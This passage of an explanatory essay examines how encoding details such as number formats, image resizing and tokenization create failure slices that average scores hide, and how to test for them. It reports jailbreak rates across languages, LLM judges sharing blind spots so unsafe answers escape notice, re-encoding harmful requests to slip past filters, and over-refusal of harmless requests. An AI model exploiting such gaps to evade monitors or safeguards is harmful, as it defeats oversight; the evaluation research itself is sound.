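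The scores are also fairly imprecise because there are only 136 families. Each family counts for 0.7 points, and the 95% interval around Astra's score could extend up to 4.5 points either way. DeepMind calculates its intervals by resampling whole families rather than single prompts, which is the right choice because related prompts tend to fail together.

### Publishing results for each question

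In medical imaging, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) called the problem of hidden slices "hidden stratification", meaning that a category in the data contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. One model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and these were the patients who still needed a diagnosis. Its overall score was reassuring largely because many of the test patients already had a drain.

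In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) asked researchers across AI to break down their scores by the features of the questions and to publish the result for every question. Anyone who suspected a weakness could then check for it without running the model again.

Practice had changed only partly by 2026. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) repeats the call to release data for individual questions, which it notes researchers routinely discard once they have computed a score. In its example, 72 newer models generally scored higher on MMLU-Pro than 66 older models had on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro is meant to be harder. The averages alone can't show whether the newer models are more capable, the questions have become too easy for current models, or the answers have leaked into the training data.

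The paper comes with a public archive, OpenEval, which holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Some of this material comes from existing projects such as HELM, which already release question-level details in their own formats. OpenEval stores the original question separately from the exact input the model received, which makes it more useful for studying encoding because the same question can reach two models in different forms. The archive can't show what happens after the input reaches a company's servers, where private software may resize a picture or split the text into tokens.

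Other releases contain less. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page in a database of test results, covers 19 models and 1,792 items from a 2,500-question test of expert knowledge. It records each answer only as right or wrong, and 61% of the model-item pairs have no result. These records are enough to calculate a slice's error rate, but not to recognise a particular kind of mistake, such as a sum in which one number has shifted three places to the left.

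The strongest argument against publishing everything is that developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test worthless. DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam private for this reason, so outsiders can examine only 112 prompts, or 28 families. That is too few to tell whether failures follow the size of a picture or the position of its patches. A compromise would be to keep the questions secret but publish the result for each one, with its image dimensions, number format and length in tokens. Software can calculate most properties of an encoding automatically, whereas hidden stratification in medicine was hard to detect partly because someone with medical training had to label the subgroups.

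### When an average is the right measure

None of this makes averages useless. Suppose that slice s makes up a share uₛ of the inputs in actual use, and that each error on it costs cₛ. The expected cost of errors per input is

Σ uₛ × cₛ × eₛ

If the test has the same mix of inputs as actual use (uₛ = wₛ), and every error costs the same amount c, this reduces to c × E. A buyer then needs only the average error rate to choose between two models. Under those conditions, a total failure on 0.2% of inputs is a small problem, and developers would do more good by improving accuracy by half a percentage point on all the other inputs.

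Average scores are also far less noisy than scores on small slices. The standard error of a 90% score is 0.25 points on 14,000 questions, but 5.7 points on 28. If a model were no worse than average on any of 1,000 slices, about 50 would still appear significantly worse by chance at the usual 5% level. A poor result on one slice is therefore a reason to test more inputs of that kind before concluding that the model has a blind spot.

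These conditions often don't hold, however. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) notes that an estimate of a model's reliability is only as good as the inputs used to make it. Numbers with the comma and period swapped, the hardest format Reddy and colleagues tested, may be absent from an American benchmark but appear on nearly every invoice a German company processes.

Some errors also do more harm than others. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* gives the example of GPT-4 checking plans for stacking blocks. GPT-4 can accept a bad plan or reject a good one, and the paper treats these as separate error rates because a single accuracy figure would combine them. The same reasoning applies to slices. Suppose each mistake on the 0.2% slice does 100 times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere, perhaps because those inputs are payments and the others are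 casual questions. If the model fails on the whole slice and on 10% of everything else, the slice contributes 0.002 × 100 = 0.20 to the expected harm, and all the other inputs contribute about 0.10. Two thirds of the expected harm then comes from a failure that changes the average score by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

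## Where encoding failures could hide unsafe behaviour

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to warn people about risks. They publish the share of test prompts on which a model does so, usually in a system card, the document that describes the tests of a new model. This score is an average as well, so it could conceal an encoding blind spot in which the model behaves unsafely. The argument that this could happen has five steps:

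1. **Safety tests cover some encodings better than others.** Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a basic test built from 6,000 handwritten prompts, which the company ran in seven languages. It ran a harder test of 140,000 prompts in English only.
2. **People send inputs in forms that the tests leave out.** They photograph documents, swap commas and full stops, and type digits in other scripts.
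3. **The same content in another form can change a model's answer.** Experiments on numbers, pictures and segmentation all support this.
4. **Some of the changed answers are unsafe.** The evidence here is indirect, because it mostly compares languages, which differ in more than their encoding.
5. **An average safety score doesn't show the change.** For rare inputs, this follows from the arithmetic of slices.

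The fourth step is the weakest in the argument, but it could hold in three ways. The hazard may lie in a detail that the encoding obscures, safe behaviour may not carry over to another language or medium, or the software that checks the model may share its blind spot. People have also deliberately re-encoded harmful inputs to get them past safety filters.

### Hazards in small details

In German, a full stop separates thousands, so a patient's notes may list a one-gram paracetamol tablet as 1.000 mg, which means one milligram in American notation. A patient who has taken four of these tablets in a day has reached the usual adult limit of 4,000 mg. A model that misreads the number calculates a total of 4 mg and may not advise against a fifth tablet.

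Safety training wouldn't prevent this. The model may reliably warn people who approach the limit, but the warning depends on a total it has got wrong. Knowing normal doses offers some protection, since a one-milligram paracetamol tablet makes no medical sense, but it helps less when both readings are plausible. For example, doctors prescribe morphine in doses near 2.5 mg and 25 mg, so a lost decimal point might not stand out.

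Resizing can remove a decimal point while leaving the digits around it legible. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. In ten-point type, a digit is about 29 pixels tall and a decimal point about 4 pixels wide. GPT-4o's high-detail setting would shrink the page to 768 by 1,086, which leaves the digit 9 pixels tall and the point barely wider than one pixel:

4 × 768 / 2,480 ≈ 1.2

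This could be more dangerous than losing the whole number, because a clear "25" gives the model no reason to request a better picture, as a blurred number would. GPT-6 Astra's default setting would keep the page at full size, so the risk is greater with older models and cheaper settings.

Medical scans can lose detail in the same way. A digital mammogram may be 4,096 pixels tall, with each pixel covering 0.07 mm. A speck of calcium 0.3 mm across, which can be an early sign of breast cancer, is about four pixels wide. Gemma 3 resizes pictures to 896 by 896 pixels, which shrinks the speck to less than one pixel and leaves at most a faint bright spot. Software built for radiologists can examine a scan in sections at full resolution, but a general assistant that receives the same scan from a patient may not.

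Alqahtani and colleagues argue that tokenizers based on word frequency capture specialist terms poorly. For a medical model, they recommend explicit rules for units of measurement, gene names and hyphenated terms such as HER-2/neu, a gene that doctors test for in breast cancer.

These examples combine real encoding rules with imagined patients. The experiments on number formats used arithmetic problems, and those on image size used general questions about pictures. They show that models misread such inputs. Harm to a patient is an inference from those results, and it would occur only if no doctor or pharmacist caught the mistake.

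### Safe behaviour in other languages and media

A model that learns to behave safely in English might do so less reliably in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites emerging evidence of this in its 2026 brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The brief describes the problem as worst in languages with little training text and in prompts that mix languages.

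AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Union measured the difference in a joint test led by Singapore. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports the results for two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules). Human annotators decided whether each response was acceptable.

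On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. (The report doesn't specify which model is which.) Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. The models did worst on jailbreaks, where at least one gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English did worse, scoring about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below it for the other.

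The institutes tested Cantonese on only some of the prompts. On those, the models were about as likely to answer safely in English and unsafely in Cantonese as the reverse, so the differences cancelled out. Most of these differences, however, reflected real differences in what the models wrote. The findings are preliminary because each language had a single scored run and most had few annotators.

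It is hard to tell how much of the gap between languages comes from encoding, because languages that need many tokens often have little training text as well. Kiswahili and Japanese partly separate these two causes. Kiswahili has relatively little training text but uses Latin letters, which take one byte each. Japanese has plenty of text, but most of its characters take three bytes and it has no spaces between words. Models did badly on jailbreaks in both languages, so neither scarce data nor encoding explains the gap by itself. Developers may also have done less safety training in both languages.

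For arithmetic in unfamiliar numeral scripts, the extra tokens explained only a fairly small part of the errors. If the same is true of safety failures, additional safety training in a language would help more than a new tokenizer. Paired tests that keep the language fixed and change only the encoding could settle whether it is.

Anthropic's figures for newer models show smaller gaps. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe response and, for Opus 4.6, the share of harmless requests it refused.

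| Language | Sonnet 4.5, unsafe responses | Opus 4.6, unsafe responses | Opus 4.6, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.40% | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 1.96% | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Chinese | 2.66% | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 1.54% | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 2.91% | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 2.08% | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 1.81% | 0.13% | 1.09% |

Sonnet 4.5 gave about twice as many unsafe responses in Korean and Chinese as in English, while Opus 4.6 gave the most in English. Tokenizers usually encode English most efficiently, so a language's token count can't determine how safely Opus 4.6 behaves in it.

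The languages fall in nearly opposite order in the last two columns. Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests most often in Arabic and Hindi, where it also gave the fewest unsafe responses, and least often in Russian and English, where it gave the most. The model therefore seems more cautious in some languages, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic also suggests that the balance of caution differs slightly between languages. The differences are all below one percentage point, and with only seven languages the pattern could be partly chance.

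A model's refusals can also depend on the medium of the prompt. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless requests, traced the problem to prompts containing images, and reduced it with further training. The model erred towards caution, and prompts with images may differ from typed ones in content as well as encoding. Still, the episode shows that developers can correct such differences once they separate results by medium.

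### Graders with the same blind spot

Safety tests produce too many responses for people to read them all, so a second model, called an LLM judge, often grades them. Similar models monitor some products in use. A judge that encodes inputs the same way as the tested model may misread the same inputs.

In the paracetamol example, a judge that also reads 1.000 mg as one milligram would check the sum, get 4 mg and accept the answer. A judge that receives the same shrunken scan can't detect the missing speck of calcium either. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person would largely solve the problem, because the judge would only have to distinguish 4 mg from 4,000 mg.

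A short calculation shows how much a shared blind spot could matter. Suppose that a model responds unsafely to 1% of inputs and that the judge overlooks 5% of unsafe responses. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of all responses that are unsafe and go unnoticed is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of the unsafe responses come from a blind spot that the judge shares. It overlooks all of those and 5% of the rest:

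0.01 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.0024, or 24 in 10,000.

Nearly five times as many unsafe responses go unnoticed. The measured rate of unsafe responses falls from 0.95% to 0.76%, so the model looks safer.

The joint test provides some evidence of how unreliable judges can be, but not of why. Vij and colleagues used a judge from a different model family and compared its decisions with those of human annotators. The judge disagreed with the annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but in no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. Most of these disagreements occurred because the judge accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. This happened in English too, so encoding is unlikely to be the main reason.

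The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the 10 to 15% gap that the test found between English and other languages. If the institutes had relied on the judge alone, its errors could have created or hidden a gap of that size. They avoided this by using the human decisions wherever those differed from the judge's.

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a different encoding. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, for example, both encode numbers in tokens of up to three digits. Models from the same company can also differ. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 use different numbers of tokens for the same text.

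Models also write some of the test prompts. For its tests of long conversations with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 play the user, following a description of the user's character, aims and tactics. Unless the description specifies otherwise, a model in this role will probably write clean, conventional text, so the conversations would contain few of the unusual formats in which blind spots occur.

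### Reasons to expect less harm

Models learn to ignore many differences in encoding. Qwen2.5-7B kept about 93% of its normal scores when researchers split the text into tokens at random. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to more than 99% of harmful requests in all seven languages tested, five of which don't use the Latin alphabet.

Alqahtani and colleagues dispute some researchers' conclusion that the choice of tokenizer hardly matters. According to an explanation they cite, comparisons find little difference because more than 90% of common words are single tokens, so changing the tokenizer affects only a small part of most inputs. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but not about the rare words and formats where tokenizers differ. They make a similar criticism of fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Two languages can have similar fertility even if the tokenizer splits words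 at meaningful places in one and arbitrarily in the other.

A model that misreads a request is also less able to help with it. To assist with something dangerous, it must understand the request well enough to answer usefully but fail to recognise the danger. In the joint test, the models produced more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. One model, asked in Telugu about a person's parents, gave a mostly incomprehensible answer that switched to English partway through. An answer like that gives little help to someone with bad intentions.

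However, understanding and caution don't always fail together. In several languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned against a harmful act and then gave partial instructions for it. The argument also doesn't apply to the patient taking paracetamol, because there the danger comes from the misreading itself.

### Safety results in system cards

Outsiders can look for uneven behaviour only where developers publish separate results. The Opus 4.6 card gives separate figures for each language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers the same seven languages but combines them in its main results for single requests. In those results, 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), and 99.53% were harmless with the system prompt used on Anthropic's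 chat site.

A pooled figure leaves room for one language to do much worse than the rest. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts and all the unsafe responses came from one of them, the rate in that language would be

7 × 5.33% ≈ 37%

without a system prompt, or about 3% on the chat site. Nothing suggests that the results were this uneven. Anthropic attributes most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which scored 96.34%, to requests about illegal drugs. But the published average can't rule it out.

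The Fable 5.1 card does break down some other results, including those for long conversations, which it reports by type of risk. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of a model, it reports coding, computer use and web browsing separately. These settings differ partly in medium, but also in task and available tools, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of encoding.

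Easy tests can also hide differences. On the basic test in the Opus 4.6 card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of harmless requests in English. On the harder English test, which surrounded harmless questions with academic framing and long justifications, it refused 8.50%, about 200 times the rate. The cause was wording, not encoding, but the basic test didn't show how heavily the model's behaviour depended on form. Anthropic didn't run the harder test in other languages.

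OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available in its products because that setting represents most use, according to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. This should help to expose encoding failures, because blind spots are more likely to affect answers that a model gives with little written reasoning. The same document adds tests of how models behave with users under 18, so OpenAI already separates safety results by type of user.

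OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. It cautions that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

### Rare failures at deployment scale

Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. The chance that a test of 10,000 queries produces at least one such answer is

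1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models receive billions of queries a day, while safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would occur about 1,000 times in a billion.

Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate such risks from small tests. Labelling each response safe or unsafe gives little information when nearly all are safe. But a model can respond differently each time to the same query, so every query has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query the model refused in the test may still have a p of one in a million.

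The method uses the riskiest queries in the test to estimate how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. If p is written as a power of ten, the size of the exponent tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of 1.5. The forecast assumes the same factor for each further tenfold increase.

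| Share of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (from the test) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (from the test) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried this method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a wide margin. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

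The forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, so a test made up of typed English can't predict failures on photographed prescriptions. Even when the distribution is the same, the forecasts may fail because they rely on risk rising gradually from common queries to rare ones. A model with a blind spot might instead fail on nearly every input in one format and almost never on anything else. If that format makes up one query in 100,000, a random test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including it, so the ten riskiest queries in the test would normally not reveal the problem.

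If a model fails on nearly every input in a particular format, the failure is easy to find for anyone who suspects it. Ten prompts written in that format would reveal more than another 10,000 chosen at random.

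## How to test for encoding failures systematically

Suppose a company is testing an assistant that explains lab reports to patients in Germany and the United States. The assistant has to correctly interpret NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure for which values below about 125 ng/l are usually reassuring. A German lab would print a value of 4,359 as 4.359. A model that reads this as a little over four would tell a patient who may have heart failure that the result is normal.

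The closest published test is *MedRepBench* (Shang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which uses 1,925 photos, PDFs and screenshots of Chinese medical reports. For the lab reports, open models had to list every test with its value, unit and normal range, and flag abnormal results. The researchers gave the models the image alone, then the image with text that character-recognition software had read from it. The table gives recall, the share of items a model got right.

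| Model | Values, image only | Values, with text | Abnormal flags, image only | Abnormal flags, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 76.3% | 84.7% | 59.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.3% | 87.4% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 64.8% | 85.6% | 66.7% | 77.6% |

Typical errors with the image alone were wrong characters in small print and confused rows in nested tables. The reference answers came from machine-read text, which may favour the models that received such text. On the other hand, Shang and colleagues removed images that were badly blurred, cut off, or less than 800 pixels on the shorter side, and these are the images in which a model is most likely to lose detail. A company testing its own product should keep such images, because patients will send them.

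### Listing the steps

The test starts with a list of everything that happens to a report before the model receives it.

| Step | What it discards or regroups | Versions to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Blur and glare remove small print | Photo, scan, screenshot |
| Saving the file | JPEG compression discards faint detail around characters | JPEG, PNG, PDF |
| Text extraction, if the app uses it | Layout disappears, so a value can end up beside the wrong test | PDF with selectable text, scanned PDF |
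| Resizing | Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels | Several image widths |
| Patches and merging | The grid groups pixels into squares and can cut through a digit | The same page shifted by a few pixels |
| Tokenizer | Digits and punctuation form groups | 4,359, 4.359 and 4 359 |

Looking up a token's embedding discards nothing, but an undertrained token has a poor one, and developers can scan the vocabulary for those directly.

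### Choosing the changes

Each change should occur in ordinary use and affect as few steps as possible. If testers compared a typed American report with a photographed German one, they couldn't tell whether the punctuation, the language or the picture caused a difference. Testers can more easily generate reports from a table of values, using software to print the same results with either country's punctuation, in either language, and save each version as a PDF and as pictures of several sizes.

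Jain and colleagues point out that retokenization isolates the encoding better than paraphrasing or reformatting. But patients don't send retokenized reports, so retokenization is more useful for tracing a failure than for measuring how often users encounter it.

Software engineers have long tested programs by changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this idea to language models in a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that should leave the answer the same. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, because two conflicting answers can't both be right. For example, when the researchers swapped place names in tweets to airlines, Google's commercial software classified the sentiment differently in 20.8% of cases. In a user study, people with CheckList found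 almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

An assistant that replied "ask your doctor" to every report would pass all the invariance tests. CheckList therefore also includes directional tests, in which the answer should change in a known way. On a German report, testers could change 4.359 to 43,59. The digits stay the same, but the value falls below 125, so the assistant should no longer call it high.

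### Checking that the answer stays the same

The value of 4.359 depends on the country's number format, as does that of 123.456 in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026). German headings on the report show which format applies, but a cropped photo may leave them out, and then the best response is to ask. People who regularly read each country's reports should therefore look at every version without seeing the original, and write down the value and whether it is abnormal. If they disagree about an item, it doesn't belong in the paired test.

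Reddy and colleagues checked all their number formats by hand and dropped 55 problems whose numbers didn't clearly belong to one format. For other numeral scripts, they accepted a conversion if at least two of four sources (native users, Google Translate and two language models) approved it. Under this rule, a conversion could pass with only the two language models' approval even if a native user rejected it, so in a medical test people should have the final say.

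The scoring software needs checking too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that read numbers in English format and marked five correct Greek answers wrong, including 17.500 for 17,500. The scorer also turned 3,5 into 35, which could make a wrong answer count as right. The scorer that Bie and colleagues used for long sums ignored commas but rejected "1 234" when the answer was 1234. Rejecting spaces hardly matters for sums in American notation, but a French test with the same scorer would show an encoding failure that didn't exist.

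### Comparing pairs of answers

The testers now run each report in both forms. Suppose they have 1,000 reports that differ only in their number format, with these results:

| | German format right | German format wrong |
|---|---|---|
| American format right | 860 | 40 |
| American format wrong | 22 | 78 |

Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 88.2%, a loss of 1.8 points, but 62 answers changed between right and wrong, or 6.2%. If the format made no difference, each of those 62 would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, so about 31 should have got worse and 31 better. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

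χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) ≈ 5.2

Here b is the number of answers that went from right to wrong, and c is the number that went from wrong to right. A value of 5.2 corresponds to p ≈ 0.02, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same formula to compare prompts on a fixed set of programming problems. The formula is unreliable when few answers change, so *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses exact coin-flip probabilities when fewer than 25 change.

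Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the two accuracies had come from separate sets of 1,000 reports, p would be about 0.2, and the testers would probably have dismissed the difference. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared paired and unpaired tests on 40 pairs of models and found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions.

McNemar's test assumes items are independent, but ten values from one blurred photo are not independent. The testers should therefore count each report once or use a method that allows for repeated items, as Reddy and colleagues did. The test also detects only a net change, so equal gains and losses cancel out, as they do in an average score.

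### Repeating the same input

Some of the 62 answers might have changed even if the format had stayed the same. To find out how many, the testers run the American version again with identical settings. Suppose 48 answers change between the two runs, 25 for the worse and 23 for the better. Random variation then accounts for most of the 62 changes, and the uneven split between 40 and 22 is the main evidence that the format matters. If only four answers change, the format caused nearly all of the 62 changes, including the improvements.

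This control is still necessary at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that the scores of an agent based on Qwen3-32B varied more between runs at zero than at 0.6. The amount of variation also depends on the task. *Merlin* (2026) reports three runs of each prompt at temperature zero, with ten prompts per model and task. On a retrieval task, all four models got the same score every time. On a classification task, Llama's score varied for three of the ten prompts.

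Several runs of each version make it possible to identify individual reports that the format affects. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of reading a report correctly in either format. The chance that it is right five times out of five in one format and wrong five times out of five in the other is

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002

The chance is lower for any other success rate, so 1,000 reports would produce at most about two such cases by chance. A dozen would be strong evidence of an encoding failure. Extra runs are especially useful at the temperatures most products use. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, randomness in the answers tends to cause more uncertainty than the choice of questions. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends inspecting the individual inputs whose results vary most, because they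 can reveal other problems in the system.

If a loss persists under this control, testers can trace it by undoing one step at a time. For example, they might type the German line into the prompt. If the model still reads 4.359 as about four, the picture isn't the cause. If it reads the typed line correctly, they can send a crop of that line or ask the model to transcribe the page.

Schild and de Melo look for patterns across image sizes. Answers that are right up to a certain size and wrong at every larger one suggest that the model shrinks images above that size. Answers that alternate between right and wrong as the white margin grows suggest a problem with patch boundaries. Guessing also produces alternating answers, so each size needs several runs.

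### Searching for unknown failures

All of this tests changes that somebody thought of. Parameter sweeps, searches for confused pairs and automatic slice discovery can suggest others.

A sweep changes one property in small steps and holds everything else constant. Bie and colleagues did this with the length of numbers, from 1 to 100 digits. To look for regular patterns, they applied a Fourier transform to the rate of misalignment errors. If e(d) is the error rate at length d, the strength of a pattern with frequency f is

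|Σ e(d) × exp(−2πi f d)|

A pattern that repeats every three digits gives a peak at f = 1/3. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits in threes, all had this peak, and the models with single-digit tokens did not. For the lab assistant, the testers could widen the page one pixel at a time and look for peaks at 1/14, 1/16, 1/28 and 1/32, which correspond to common patch sizes.

A sweep can detect dips that are too small to identify at any single setting. With 100 problems at each length and an accuracy of 80%, each point has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Pooling the multiples of three up to 99 and comparing them with all the other lengths reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.9 points. But a sweep tests only the property it varies, and a Fourier transform finds only patterns that repeat at regular intervals.

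A confused-pair search, like the one for pictures that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 separates, also works on text. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, built a system called MultiMon to do this for the text encoder of CLIP, which many image generators used:

1. It compares all pairs of captions in a collection, and keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP encodes most similarly among those that a second encoder clearly separates (a similarity below 0.7).
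2. A language model reads these pairs and describes what they have in common, such as CLIP ignoring the difference between "a few" and "many".
3. The language model writes new pairs that fit each description, and the system checks whether CLIP confuses those too.

MultiMon found 14 kinds of failure. Five image generators, including Midjourney and DALL-E, made mistakes 80.0% of the time on its new pairs, compared with 20.5% on pairs from a simpler method. Pairs found with an open encoder can therefore also expose failures in commercial systems.

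The failures the search finds depend on the language model, the captions, and the second encoder. GPT-4 identified all 14 failures, but GPT-3.5 found only eight. One collection of captions revealed confusion about numbers but not about time, which showed up only in the other collection. The search also misses any difference that the second encoder doesn't capture. The lab testers can avoid that problem because they know what each page says. They can generate pages that differ by one digit or decimal point, run them through an open vision encoder, and list the pairs with the most similar encodings. These pairs are only candidate failures, since the full model may still tell the pages apart.

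Slice discovery starts from the errors and looks for properties that the failed items share. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods relied on recorded properties of the data, so they could find a pattern only if someone had recorded the right property. Later methods grouped inputs with similar embeddings, but *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that these groups are often incoherent and hard to interpret. These methods also can't separate inputs such as 4.359 and 4,359 if the encoder can't distinguish them.

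Newer methods either label the data first or propose explanations and test them. *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes failure patterns for vision systems, such as an object in an unusual setting, and checks each one statistically. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) extends slice discovery to language models. Recording the file type, image width, number format and token count of every report would let even a simple method find many of the lab assistant's encoding failures.

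Developers of open models can also rank items by how badly the tokenizer splits them, using the penalties that Pawar and colleagues developed, and test the worst first. Accuracy differed noticeably between the tenth of items with the highest penalties and the tenth with the lowest. But the penalties require the model's embeddings or token probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide in full.

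### Testing many formats

Testing every combination of formats quickly becomes impractical. Three number formats, two languages, four file types and five image sizes make 120 versions of each report, so running each version five times for 1,000 reports takes 600,000 requests. It takes fewer requests to change one thing at a time on 200 reports, run larger tests only where something seems wrong, and then combine the changes that lowered scores.

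*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a search that generates prompt layouts that mean the same thing but differ in capital letters, spaces and separators, such as "Passage:" and "PASSAGE -". It reports the spread, which is the gap between the best and worst accuracy. To save money, it tests the layouts in small batches and gives more questions to those that might be the best or worst.

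With GPT-3.5, the search covered 320 layouts on each of 53 tasks for less than $10 per task on average. The median spread was 6.4 percentage points. The largest spread found for any model was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. Changing the layout could change which of two models did better.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) continues this work with 140,000 responses from four models. It also measures whether software can extract an answer from each response, and finds that extraction failures explain much of the difference in accuracy. A model may therefore give the right answer in a form the software can't extract. Changing a prompt's layout usually changes the visible text as well as the tokens, so neither study isolates the effect of encoding.

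The spread between the best and worst formats also tends to exaggerate real differences. If ten formats were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best and worst scores would still be about 3 points apart on average.

Testing many formats also makes false alarms more likely. Holm's method corrects for this by setting a stricter limit for the smallest p-value. With eight formats, the smallest must be below 0.05 / 8 ≈ 0.006, the next below 0.05 / 7, and so on until one fails. The German format's p of 0.02 would no longer be significant. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) reports a difference between two models whose p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.104 after Holm's correction.

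A format may still be harmful even if its result fails the correction. If the true effect were as large as in the example, the testers would need about 2,400 reports for an 80% chance of meeting the stricter limit. They should confirm any first-round result on new reports, because the formats that looked worst probably did so partly by chance.

### Rerunning safety tests

The same procedure can show whether a safety score depends on the form of the test prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this dependence a testable concern, not yet a demonstrated effect, because most evidence on formatting comes from capability tests. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) have since tested it in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They gave five models 370 harmful requests in the original English, as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of both languages, and as an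 indirect question. They wrote all the versions in advance so that every model received the same text. The table shows how often each model gave useful harmful content.

| Model | Original | Worst single form | At least one of the five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
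| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 McNemar tests, six remained significant after Holm's correction, and in five of those the new form made the model safer. The only significant increase in unsafe answers was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests became unsafe and two became safe. However, the tests had a median of only 26 changed answers, so they could reliably detect only splits of about 78% to 22% or more extreme.

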